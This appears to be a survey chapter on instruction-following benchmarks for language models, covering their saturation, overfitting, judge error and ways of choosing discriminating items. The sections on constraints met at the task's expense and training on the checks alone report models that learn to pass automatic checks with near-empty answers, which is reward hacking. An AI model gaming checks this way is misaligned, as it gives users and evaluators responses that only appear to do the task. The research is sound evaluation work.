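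People wrote all the prompts and grading criteria for AdvancedIF, which He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, presented. It has 1,645 prompts of three kinds: single requests with at least six instructions, conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and conversations governed by a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. The writers kept only prompts on which a model had failed. A response passes if an LLM judge finds that it meets every criterion, and there are six to ten of these on average, depending on the kind of prompt. These were the scores in November 2025:

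| Model | Single request | Earlier instructions | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 67.1 | 59.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.9 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.9 |

GPT-5 leads Gemini 3 Pro by an average of 3.2 points, or about 2.2 standard errors, so AdvancedIF only just separates them. Almost none of that lead comes from following instructions given earlier in a conversation, where the two are 0.6 points apart. These conversations were harder for both models than the single requests, but separated them less clearly.

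## Whether a near-ceiling score shows that the skill is mastered

Scores of about 95% on IFEval would show that the leading models have mastered instruction following only if the benchmark's prompts resemble the instructions people give and responses that pass its checks also do the task. Scores could also be high because developers trained their models on the same types of constraint, because IFEval covers too narrow a range of requests, or because models do the task less well in order to satisfy the constraints. Researchers have tested these explanations by giving models new types of constraint and reworded or unusual requests, and by grading how well the models do the task.

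### How high the scores are

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 46 models on IFEval in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. GPT-5 did best, satisfying every constraint on 95.9% of the prompts under strict scoring, and the fifth-best model scored 93.3%. The gap between these two scores is 1.9 times its standard error, so an unpaired comparison doesn't quite separate the models.

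Some strong models score lower. In *STAIF*, GPT-4.1 completed 87.8% of the prompts and DeepSeek-V3.2 86.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 89.1% in *SEIF*, even with loose scoring. Researchers other than the models' developers measured all these scores, and none of the models is among the leaders as of December 2026. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) says that several developers now report only IFBench scores for instruction following.

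Lambert, one of IFBench's designers, says in the course lecture *Lecture 12* that most benchmarks saturate at 90% to 95% because some of their answer keys are wrong. Dong and colleagues corrected flawed IFEval prompts before testing, so faulty items should account for less of GPT-5's 4.1% shortfall from a perfect score.

### New types of constraint

Developers have openly trained models on IFEval's constraint types. Pyatkin and colleagues cite the technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, whose developers combined synthetic requests with constraints from IFEval's list. To test whether models could follow constraints they hadn't been trained on, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 new types for IFBench. One requires two statements for every question, and another allows only words whose length is a prime number.

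IFBench has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each. Most combine a new constraint with a request that was withheld from the public release of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. People checked that each constraint made sense for its request.

When IFBench appeared in July 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models overfit to IFEval's 25 constraint types, meaning they had learned those types without learning to follow constraints in general. But the team also chose IFBench's constraints to be challenging. Alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables is harder than avoiding commas, even for a model that has practiced neither. The gap between models' scores on the two benchmarks therefore doesn't show how much of their high IFEval scores comes from practice.

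Pyatkin and colleagues found more direct evidence of overfitting in another experiment. They trained Tülu 3 8B on IFEval's constraint types but changed their numbers. For example, the limit on sentences was between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. This model scored consistently lower on IFEval than one trained on the test's range, so some of what it had learned was specific to the numbers it practiced. A model trained on a wider range that included the test's numbers did at least as well as the one trained on the test's range, and often better.

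The team also released IFTrain, a training set with 29 further types of constraint and programs to check them. They trained models on IFTrain and IFEval constraints by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses that pass the checks. A version of Tülu 3 8B rose from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, and from 7.0% to 48.1% on constraints about individual words.

These gains overstate how well the training carries over to unfamiliar constraints, because some of IFTrain's constraint types closely resemble IFBench's. Both sets include instructions to place a keyword at an exact position in a particular sentence and to copy a marked span of the prompt. Both also include palindrome constraints, which require one palindrome in IFTrain and at least ten in IFBench.

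### How long IFBench stayed hard

In late November 2026, Grok 4.3 had the top score, 83.3%, on the *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 both had 82.9%. As of December 2026, none of the three is among the strongest models overall.

The 0.4-point gap between first and second place is about one prompt. With one response per prompt, the gap has a standard error of 3.1 points, so a model would have to score about 77% or less to be distinguishable from the leader. The top three models are therefore statistically tied, although they are still 17 points below the maximum.

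The best scores reached 83% within 16 months on a test where most leading models had scored below 50%. On IFEval, GPT-4 completed 76.9% of the prompts in November 2023. Twenty months later, Pyatkin and colleagues described the benchmark as saturated, with some models of only 2 billion parameters scoring above 80%. Two benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, but both suggest that a fixed, public set of checkable constraints challenges leading models for only a year or two.

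The rise on IFBench could come from better general ability, from training on similar constraints, or from both. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 27B handled IFBench's constraints better with reasoning turned on. But targeted training can also lift a small model past a much larger one. *STAIF* describes a training method that brought an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 to an average of 92.0% over IFEval's four scores, the same as Gemini 2.5. On IFBench, the small model averaged 52.7% and Gemini 2.5 averaged 46.4%.

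### The same requests in other words

A model that has mastered a constraint should also follow it when the request changes slightly. For IFEval++, Dong and colleagues had a language model write nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three reword the prompt, three add an extra constraint that doesn't count toward the score, and three change the task or the constraint itself, for example by asking for a blog post of around 450 words instead of at least 400. A second model with access to the checking programs' code filtered out faulty variants.

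The main score, *reliable@10*, is the share of the 541 prompts for which a model passes the original and all nine variants. The middle columns of the table show how often a model passed the original and all three variants of one kind:

| Model | IFEval | Reworded | Extra constraint | Changed task or constraint | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
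| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

GPT-5's score falls from 95.9% to 78.4% when it has to pass all ten versions instead of one, so the drop doesn't mean that the variants are harder for it than the originals. If it passed each version 95.9% of the time and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time.

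Results for single variants suggest that GPT-5 doesn't depend much on IFEval's exact wording. It passed both the original and one variant on 93.0% to 93.7% of prompts, depending on the kind of variant. Its pass rate on the variants alone must be at least that high, so it is at most about 3 points below its score on the originals.

The result still counts against mastery in a practical sense. On about 95 of the 541 prompts, GPT-5 passed the original but failed at least one close variant, so someone who sees it follow an instruction once can't be sure it will follow a similar one.

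IFEval++ also separates strong models better than IFEval does. The five models with the highest IFEval scores are 7.8 points apart on reliable@10, or 3.0 standard errors, although reliable@10 requires ten times as many responses. Some models also rank differently on the two measures. Gemma 3 27B is 17th among the 26 open models on IFEval, with 84.3%, but seventh on reliable@10, with 61.6%.

Developers could train for this test too. When Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on other variants of IFEval's prompts, its reliable@10 rose above 45%. Training on general instructions lowered the score slightly.

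### Requests that go against a model's habits

Models learn habits in training, such as breaking advice into bullet points and giving correct answers. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can drop these habits when a user asks them to. Its 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, are of eight kinds. These include requests for code without comments, deliberately wrong answers, and unconventional formatting, such as detailed advice with no lists or paragraph breaks.

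An LLM judge grades the responses. Zhang and colleagues raised its accuracy from 88% to 98%, measured against scores verified by experts, partly by choosing a different judge model for each kind of question. The table shows some of the English results, all for models from 2025:

| Model | Overall | Unconventional formatting | Deliberately wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high reasoning effort) | 75.7 | 68.4 | 78.9 |
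| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 73.7 | 72.7 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.6 | 56.6 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 (reasoning on) | 67.2 | 47.5 | 90.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.6 | 71.7 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 30.8 |

The formatting results are the most relevant to IFEval, which also tests formatting. No model scored above 73% on the English formatting questions, although there are only 41 of them. This result supports the view that IFEval's constraints are too narrow to represent even formatting instructions in general.

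A low score on instructions to give wrong answers is harder to interpret. Developers train models to be accurate, so a model may be able to write a wrong answer but tend not to. Zhang and colleagues compare the benchmark to an IQ test, whose unfamiliar puzzles measure an ability that people use elsewhere, and they don't claim that the instructions are useful in themselves. The comparison would be more convincing if Inverse IFEval scores predicted how well models follow ordinary requests that are rare in training.

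### Constraints met at the task's expense

Models can satisfy familiar constraints and still fail at the task. Qi and colleagues found this when they added constraints to problems that models had already solved. In another part of the January 2026 study, eight models had to solve math problems using one to 16 keywords from their own earlier solutions. On average, the models satisfied over 94% of these constraints but solved only 84% of the problems. Most of the loss in accuracy came with the first five keywords.

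The constraints probably didn't cause all of the loss. In a related experiment, Qi and colleagues reworded the problems to make them longer without adding constraints. Six models solved an average of 94.6% of these, compared with 89.4% when the original problems came with five constraints of different types. About half of the loss therefore appeared with rewording alone, though the team calls that drop negligible. The automatic grader also rejected some correct solutions because they were in the wrong format, such as an answer without its unit.

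IFEval scores are a poor measure of how well a model can still solve a task while following constraints. GLM-Z1-32B satisfied 90.5% of IFEval's constraints and Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 93.5%. But when Qi and colleagues added constraints to coding problems that each model had already solved, GLM-Z1-32B solved 38.2% of them again and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 92.6%.

IFBench scores also don't measure how well a response answers the underlying request. Yoon and colleagues had three LLM judges rate this for leading models' IFBench responses, and models that satisfied more constraints tended to get lower ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation and was rated 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but was rated 2.00.

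Some loss of quality is unavoidable. One of IFBench's constraints requires a response with no spaces between words, which can't be as readable as an ordinary response. A model that ignores such a constraint fails the check but keeps its high rating, so the pattern is partly a trade-off built into the test. But the loss was avoidable in the five-number answer, since an explanation can easily contain exactly five numbers.

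### Training on the checks alone

Reinforcement learning can make this problem much worse when the reward depends only on programs that check constraints. Meeting the checks without doing the task is a form of *reward hacking*. Goldstein and colleagues compared two training sets for Qwen2.5-7B: IFTrain, and their own LIFT-Train, which also rewards a response for covering the requested content. The table gives scores before training and after 180 steps:

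| Benchmark | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

The model trained on IFTrain soon earned the maximum reward, but the median length of its responses fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of its responses scored at least 0.8 out of 1 with fewer than 30 words. With LIFT-Train, no response did so, and the median stayed above 380 words.

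LIFT-Train asks for longer documents, which could explain why its answers stayed long. But answers didn't shrink sharply in another run that rewarded content and used only LIFT-Train's short, IFEval-style prompts. The shrinking answers are stronger evidence of reward hacking than the drop on AdvancedIF, which is only about one standard error.

The same table shows that a model can score high on the constraints it practiced while barely improving on others. LIFT-Train raised the small model's LIFT-Bench score by 40 points, almost to the 83.2% that Claude Opus 5 averaged over the same ten splits. None of the small model's other four scores rose by more than 1.1 points.

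Yoon and colleagues found a similar drop in quality in five small-model set-ups. Training on the checks alone raised the average IFBench score from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the quality rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Quality fell most on prompts where the model had learned to pass a check it used to fail.

Their remedy, CALIF, adds a bonus to the reward if the response is still a probable answer to the request without its constraints. It gives no reward if the response is more probable than the model's original unconstrained answer, because such responses tend to be repetitive. With CALIF, the IFBench score rose only to 34.6%, but the quality rating stayed at 4.6. Pyatkin and colleagues got a similar result with Tülu 3. When they added a reward for general quality, the model scored 30% on IFBench instead of 44.6%, but recovered most of its lost score on AlpacaEval 2. In both studies,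 much of the gain on IFBench disappeared when the reward was also designed to preserve quality.

These experiments used small models, and most trained them only on instruction following. Developers of leading models train on many tasks at once, which may limit the loss of quality. But Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of models from the Olmo 3 family, whose training also mixed tasks, and found that reinforcement learning raised constraint satisfaction and lowered quality in every pair.

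### What a high score does establish

IFEval tests whether models follow simple, checkable instructions, and a high score is good evidence that a model can. Someone who asks for a reply without commas benefits when the model complies, even if it was trained specifically to do so. Training on a type of constraint is a problem only when people take the resulting score as evidence about other types.

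The progress also extends beyond IFEval's exact prompts. IFEval++ has ten versions of each prompt, and GPT-3.5 Turbo passed all ten for 27.9% of the prompts, while GPT-5 passed all ten for 78.4%. Dong and colleagues published the variants after both models came out, so the developers couldn't have trained either model on them.

Small models also score well below the ceiling on IFEval. In *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), experimental models completed about 35% to 37% of the prompts. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B that scored between 69.3% and 72.5%. Even with this room to improve, differences between models can still be unclear. The best of these versions beat the standard one by 2.2 points, or 12 prompts, which is only 0.8 standard errors in an unpaired comparison.

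Repeating the test on the same model also changes the score. While developing Olmo 3, Lambert and colleagues ran IFEval three times on each of 14 models and found that scores typically varied by 0.88 points. As a rule of thumb, Lambert treats a gap of about one point between two companies' announced scores as noise.

Researchers also use IFEval to check that a change to a model hasn't harmed its ability to follow instructions. For instance, *Online Dynamic Batching with Formal Guarantees for LLM Training* (2026) uses it to test a new way of grouping training examples. In all four set-ups, average scores were slightly higher than with the standard method, so there was no sign of harm.

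A benchmark can still detect a decline in a model that scores near the ceiling, because the score has room to fall. With 541 prompts, an unpaired comparison can detect a drop from 95% to 92%, while a model that starts at 70% has to fall to about 64% for the drop to be detectable. But the benchmark checks only the constraints, so developers also need to test whether the responses still do the task.

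## Why a hard benchmark can still fail to separate models

A low average score shows that models have room to improve, but not that the benchmark can rank them. Suppose two tests of 100 prompts both have an average score of 40%. On the first, every model passes the same 40 prompts, so they all tie. On the second, scores run from 20% to 60%. The tests are equally difficult, but only the second ranks the models. On LIFT-Bench's whole-response tasks, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 nano tied at 0.71, far below the maximum score.

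A harder benchmark can be worse than an easier one at separating a given group of models. In *Benchmark^2*, 11 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters score from 37% to 87% on IFEval and from 11% to 32% on IFBench. If both tests had 300 prompts, the gap between the best and worst models would be about 14.7 standard errors on IFEval and 6.5 on IFBench. The paper's discriminability score is nevertheless higher for IFBench (0.31 versus 0.23) because it divides the spread of the scores by their average, so a low average raises it. IFBench may still be the better test for leading models, which have little room left to improve on IFEval.

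Very hard items separated models poorly. Across 15 benchmarks, keeping only the items that most models failed gave a discriminability score of 0.26, compared with 0.34 for a random selection and 0.47 for items of medium difficulty. Rankings based on the hardest items also agreed least with the full benchmarks' rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.93 for the medium items.

### Prompts that every model passes or fails

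A prompt that every model passes or every model fails changes all the scores equally, so it can't help rank the models. Such prompts made up 40% of the ComplexIF tasks that Xu and colleagues analyzed and 28% of CSE's solvable prompts, which left 2,952 CSE prompts that could help rank models.

Vasileva tried to keep such prompts out of CSE by piloting each constraint and rejecting those that were far too easy or too hard. One rejected constraint required short and long words to alternate, and none of the three models in the pilot ever satisfied it. Removing the gap in length between "short" and "long" words didn't help, and neither did accepting responses in which only 75% of the words followed the pattern. Vasileva's explanation is that short words such as "the" and "and" are too common in English for strict alternation. If the constraint had stayed in the pool, about a third of the twelve-constraint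 prompts would have included it, and probably no model would have completed any of them. The benchmark would have looked harder but ranked the models less well.

A benchmark with a mid-range average score can also contain many uninformative constraints. Grok 4.1 satisfied 54.9% of CSE's constraints when they appeared alone, but it almost never satisfied seven of the 36 types, such as an exact number of characters, and almost always satisfied another seven. Those 14 types would be little help in detecting a small improvement in Grok.

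Removing prompts that all models pass or all fail is easy, but finding the most discriminating of the rest takes results from many models. Vasileva tried to estimate each prompt's discrimination with the two-parameter model, which meant estimating about 5,900 quantities from 44,280 pass-or-fail results. The calculation did not converge, and it put the best and worst models 27 units of ability apart, compared with about 7 in the Rasch model. She cites a recommended minimum of 200 test-takers for this kind of analysis, but she had only 15 models.

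A simpler measure, the correlation between models' results on one prompt and their overall scores, has the same problem. With 15 models, a prompt that doesn't separate them will show a correlation above 0.51 about 2.5% of the time, so about 74 of 2,952 such prompts would look highly discriminating by chance. With 200 models, the corresponding threshold is only 0.14.

### Faults in scoring

When a model omits the markers around its answer, CSE's program checks the model's reasoning as well as the answer. A model working out how to avoid the letter "k" will probably write "k" in its reasoning, so it fails even if its answer is correct.

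Most models used the markers in at least 90% of their responses, but DeepSeek V4 Pro used them in 73% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47%. One appendix instead gives 47% as the share of Gemini's responses without usable markers, but the figure is about half either way. Vasileva considers missing markers a failure to follow instructions, but the markers are only one instruction, and a response without them can lose credit for every constraint in the prompt.

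This kind of fault affects the two pass rates differently. Suppose model A satisfies 80% of constraints and model B 60%, failures are independent, and each prompt has eight constraints. If half of model A's responses lack markers and fail every check, the scores become:

| | Constraint-level | Task-level |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, all markers present | 80% | 16.8% |
| Model A, half the markers missing | 40% | 8.4% |
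| Model B | 60% | 1.7% |

Model A trails model B on the constraint-level rate but leads on the task-level rate. This helps explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks much higher on tasks than on constraints in CSE, although the weighting of long lists also contributes. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 22.4% on both rates, which put it 14th on constraints and seventh on tasks.

Vasileva attributes DeepSeek's identical scores to missing markers, but missing markers affected only 27% of its responses, so they can explain at most 27 points of its losses. The limit on response length probably explains much of the rest. In the follow-up test with a higher limit, DeepSeek's task-level rate dropped below 50% at five constraints instead of three. Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher limit than most models in the main test, which may partly explain its lead over them.

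Even a generous token limit doesn't help if a model never stops reasoning. Xu and colleagues first ran Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning on and had it always choose the most probable next token. On 907 of ComplexIF's 1,245 verifiable tasks (73%), it repeated itself until it reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens and gave no answer. With the developer's recommended settings, it reached the limit on only 2.1% of tasks.

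Faults in the checking programs can be just as large. One CSE constraint is a logic puzzle answered in JSON. The program read everything from the first opening brace to the last closing brace, so it rejected correct answers when a response contained more than one JSON object. According to Vasileva's audit, fixing this would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate on the puzzle from 15% to 59%, and she made the correction before the final analysis. A similar fault remains in the program that reads ordered lists, and it caused about 27% of the failures the audit sampled for that constraint. The audit chose responses that nearly passed, so the share among all failures is probably lower.

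Programs that check responses can also accept a shortcut. One prompt asked for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forward and backward. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted and revised seven different sentences but failed because two of the three mirrored pairs were off by one word. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end. Copying accounted for 83.3% of Llama's passes on this constraint and at most 8% of the Claude models' passes. The constraint therefore partly measures how readily a model copies, and making it harder to satisfy without copying would increase that effect.

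### Errors by the judge

An LLM judge makes two kinds of error: rejecting a constraint that the response satisfies, and accepting one that it doesn't. Let $s$ be the share of satisfied constraints that the judge accepts, and $c$ the share of failed constraints that it rejects. If a model satisfies a share $p$ of its constraints, the judge reports

$$p' = sp + (1-c)(1-p) = (1-c) + (s+c-1)\,p.$$

The first term, $1-c$, is the same for every model, so it cancels when we subtract one model's score from another's:

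$$p'_A - p'_B = (s+c-1)(p_A - p_B).$$

Judging errors therefore multiply every gap between models by $s+c-1$. This factor is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that decides by tossing a coin.

If $s$ and $c$ are both 0.9, the factor is 0.8. Models that satisfy 98% and 95% of constraints appear to satisfy 88.4% and 86.0%. A perfect model scores 90%, so anyone who assumes a ceiling of 100% would overestimate the room for improvement. These error rates are realistic, since GPT-4's verdicts matched the experts' 89% of the time in InfoBench's test and 88% in FollowBench's.

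Judge error is especially costly near the ceiling. The table shows how many independent checks it takes for the gap to reach 1.96 standard errors:

| True pass rates | Reported pass rates | Checks with a perfect judge | Checks with this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% and 95% | 88.4% and 86.0% | about 286 | about 1,487 |
| 60% and 50% | 58% and 50% | about 188 | about 296 |

The judge's mistakes shrink both gaps by a fifth, but the easy test then needs about five times as many checks as it would with a perfect judge, and the harder one only 1.6 times as many. With a perfect judge, scores near 100% vary little by chance because there are few real failures, so the judge's mistakes add a lot of variation by comparison. Scores of 50% or 60% already vary a lot, so the mistakes add little.

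If researchers know $s$ and $c$, they can solve the first formula for $p$ and recover the true pass rate on average. This correction doesn't help separate the models, because it multiplies the gap between them and its standard error by the same factor.

A lenient judge can hide most of the difference between models. In the LIFT study, people found 78 failures, and Gemma 4 31B, acting as the judge, rejected only ten of them when given the whole document. If that rate held across the benchmark, a true gap of 10 points would appear as at most 1.3 points. Showing the judge only the relevant text would raise that maximum to 4.2 points.

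The formula assumes that the judge treats both models alike. If the judge accepts 92% of one model's satisfied constraints and 90% of the other's, the models will appear about 2 points apart even when both satisfy 98% of constraints. That gap is almost as large as the real difference in the first row of the table.

### Three judges, one set of responses

Xu and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters on ComplexIF's judged split, which has 1,471 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss-120b each graded the same responses from 14 models. These are some of the task-level pass rates:

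| Model tested | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0 | 73.3 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0 | 71.7 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.8 | 68.1 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 67.6 | 60.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 55.3 | 48.0 | 55.5 |

Changing the judge moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average and by up to 8.7. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge for 12 of the 14 models, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13. Yet the three judges ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97 between any two judges.

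The judges agreed less on individual constraints. Any two gave the same verdict on 93% to 95% of the judged constraints, but each judge passed about 90% of them, so two judges would agree about 85% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, the share of the remaining possible agreement that they achieved, was only 0.53 to 0.64. Xu and colleagues suggest that the disagreements average out over thousands of verdicts, which would explain why the rankings are stable. The wide spread of the models' scores also helps, since the best and worst are 23.5 points apart on the three judges' average.

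That stability doesn't extend to close comparisons between strong models. Claude Opus 4.6 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.0 points when Opus itself is the judge, by 3.2 with gpt-oss-120b and by 1.6 with GPT-5.5. In an unpaired comparison, these leads are 4.0, 1.9 and 1.0 standard errors, so the judge determines whether the benchmark separates the two models.

Claude Opus 4.6 may favor models from its own developer. It scores the three Claude models an average of 7.6 points higher than the other two judges do, compared with 4.8 points higher for the other 11 models, but three models are too few to be sure. Xu and colleagues checked for self-preference in gpt-oss-120b and found no clear sign of it. Gpt-oss-120b scores itself 2.8 points higher than the other judges do, but it raises other weak models' scores by similar amounts and scores strong models more strictly. This narrows the gap between the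 best and worst models to 18.7 points, compared with at least 25.3 under either of the other judges.

### Constraints that nobody can satisfy together

Impossible tasks lower the highest score a model can reach, so strong models can have less room to improve than their scores suggest. Suppose no response can complete a quarter of a benchmark's tasks, and two models complete 96% and 92% of the rest. Their scores are 72% and 69%. The better model appears to have 28 points left to gain, but it can gain only three because the maximum possible score is 75%.

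Akhtar and colleagues list flaws in the benchmark as one possible reason that models tie well below 100%. They note that researchers rarely have a reliable estimate of the highest achievable score, so it is hard to tell whether such a benchmark is saturated or merely stagnated.

Impossible tasks also increase the number of tasks needed to separate models. An unpaired comparison of the two models above would need about 1,770 tasks instead of 269. A paired comparison would need only about 360, because tasks that both models fail cancel out.

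The effect of contradictory constraints depends on whether the pass rate counts individual constraints or whole tasks. If two constraints in a list of twelve contradict each other, a response can still satisfy eleven of the twelve, or 92%. But every response fails the task as a whole, because passing requires satisfying all twelve.

CSE and ComplexIF keep such tasks out in different ways. CSE's check for known contradictions takes little compute and doesn't depend on what any model can do, but it catches only the conflicts the designer thought of. For example, one constraint type requires every sentence to start with a given letter, and another requires the sentences' first letters to spell a word such as "DREAM". No response can satisfy both, yet Vasileva's written description of the checks doesn't mention this pair. If the program also misses it, about 10% of randomly drawn twelve-constraint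 sets would contain the pair.

Vasileva also wrote 444 deliberately impossible prompts, such as one that bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". No model passed any of them, which is good evidence that the checking programs don't pass responses to impossible prompts, but it doesn't show that all the ordinary prompts are possible.

ComplexIF uses a *solvability filter*, which keeps only tasks that a strong model has solved. This shows that each task is possible, at least under the checks used at the time. After Xu and colleagues updated the checking programs, the stored solutions to three tasks no longer passed. The researchers kept those tasks and counted them as failures for every model.

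The filter also removes candidate tasks that are too hard for the model doing the filtering, so it favors tasks that suit that model. Suppose two equally good models each solve 500 of 1,000 candidate tasks, and 300 of those tasks are solved by both. If the benchmark keeps only the tasks that model A solved, model A scores 100% and model B scores 60%. If it keeps the 700 tasks that at least one of them solved, both score 71%.

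On ComplexIF's verifiable split, this bias is probably small for the models tested. The filter that kept 1,010 of the 1,245 tasks used GPT-5.4, which wasn't one of the 14 models compared. The filter that kept the other 235 used Claude Opus 4.6, which was one of them. Those 235 tasks were easier for almost every model, by up to 12.0 points, so the choice of filtering model affected the difficulty.

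The judged split gives more reason for concern. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the tasks and criteria, solved each task at least once during filtering, and was one of the three judges. It also came first, 3.6 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the judges' average. It may be the best model on these tasks, but the design can't rule out that its role in creating and judging them gave it an advantage.

Filtering for failures, as MultiChallenge did, has the opposite bias. It puts the models used for filtering at a disadvantage against models that weren't.

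A third method, used by COLLIE, is to take constraints from existing texts, so each set has at least one known solution. This requires neither a list of conflicts nor a filtering model, but it can produce only combinations that already occur in the source texts.

### Choosing the items that separate models

Some researchers improve a benchmark by testing it and then removing items that don't help rank the models. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for financial reports in *FinResearchBench II*. Ten commercial AI systems each wrote one report for each of 104 user requests, and language models proposed 14,450 yes-or-no criteria for grading the reports. The criteria covered instruction following, insight, completeness and readability.

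Luan and colleagues first kept only the 3,687 criteria on which three LLM judges agreed about all ten reports. They then removed 1,056 criteria that every report met and 31 that every report failed, which left 2,600. The gap between the best and worst systems grew from 25.63 to 36.35 points, and the ranking stayed the same. They conclude that the final set separates the systems better.

But the wider gap comes entirely from dividing by a smaller number. The published percentages imply these counts:

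| | All 3,687 criteria | Final 2,600 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 2,579 met (69.95%) | 1,523 met (58.58%) |
| Perplexity | 1,634 met (44.32%) | 578 met (22.23%) |
| *Difference* | 945 criteria (25.63 points) | 945 criteria (36.35 points) |

Removing a criterion that every system meets takes one point from each, so the ranking can't change. The systems still disagree on the same criteria, so an exact paired test gives the same result before and after. Removing these criteria does save money, because the judges check 29% fewer criteria when they grade a new system.

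The filter could still have been a poor fit for new systems, so Luan and colleagues tested it on systems that hadn't influenced the selection. For each of the 120 ways to pick seven of the ten systems, they chose the criteria using only those seven and then ranked all ten. The three systems left out kept their relative order in 112 of the 120 cases.

Requiring the judges to agree may help separate models more than removing unanimous criteria does, because it removes questions that the judges are likely to get wrong. When three financial analysts checked a sample, all three agreed on 83.4% of the verdicts on which the judges were unanimous. In those cases, the analysts and the judges reached the same verdict 98.67% of the time. The requirement also narrows the test, since only about a quarter of the candidate criteria remained.

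*Benchmark^2* keeps about 35% of items, favoring those that spread the models out and those that larger models rarely fail when smaller models in the same family pass them. The rank correlation with the full benchmarks was 0.93, and the discriminability score rose from 0.34 to 0.47, but choosing items of medium difficulty did just as well on both measures. The method mainly made rankings more stable across repeated samples of items. The average correlation between those rankings was 0.69, compared with 0.51 for medium difficulty and 0.59 for the full benchmarks.

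Items that separate one group of models may not separate another. *Benchmark^2* also used its selected items to rank three models that had played no part in the selection, none of which had instruction training. Their ranks moved by an average of 1.3 places out of 14 on the group of benchmarks that includes IFEval and IFBench.

Other studies use item response theory to choose items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) takes the results of many models on a public leaderboard and removes items with an average score above 95% or a correlation below 0.1 with the models' total scores. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) reports that smaller sets of items, chosen with a neural network, separated the top models better, but it tested only 12 models. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) points out that this method relies on a single best estimate for each item and ignores its uncertainty. Some items may therefore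 have been chosen because of chance errors in their estimates.

Selecting larger blocks of items reduces that risk, because there are more results for each block. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which covers 30 benchmarks and 375 open models, found that removing the noisiest subtasks made scores on multi-task benchmarks more reliable.

An item that ranks models badly may have a wrong answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for items where the models' answers fit a different key better. In one set of chat comparisons, it flagged 43 of 292 items as likely errors. Correcting the key is better than deleting the item, because the question may still be good.

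Items that every current model fails are also worth reviewing before anyone removes them. ComplexIF includes a request for a 26-sentence story whose sentences start with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the 14 models failed all 369 of their combined attempts, and anyone testing only those models would have judged the task useless or impossible. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in four of its 31 attempts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in two. Removing these tasks would raise scores by at most 1.0 point and wouldn't change the ranking, but keeping them could help separate stronger models later.
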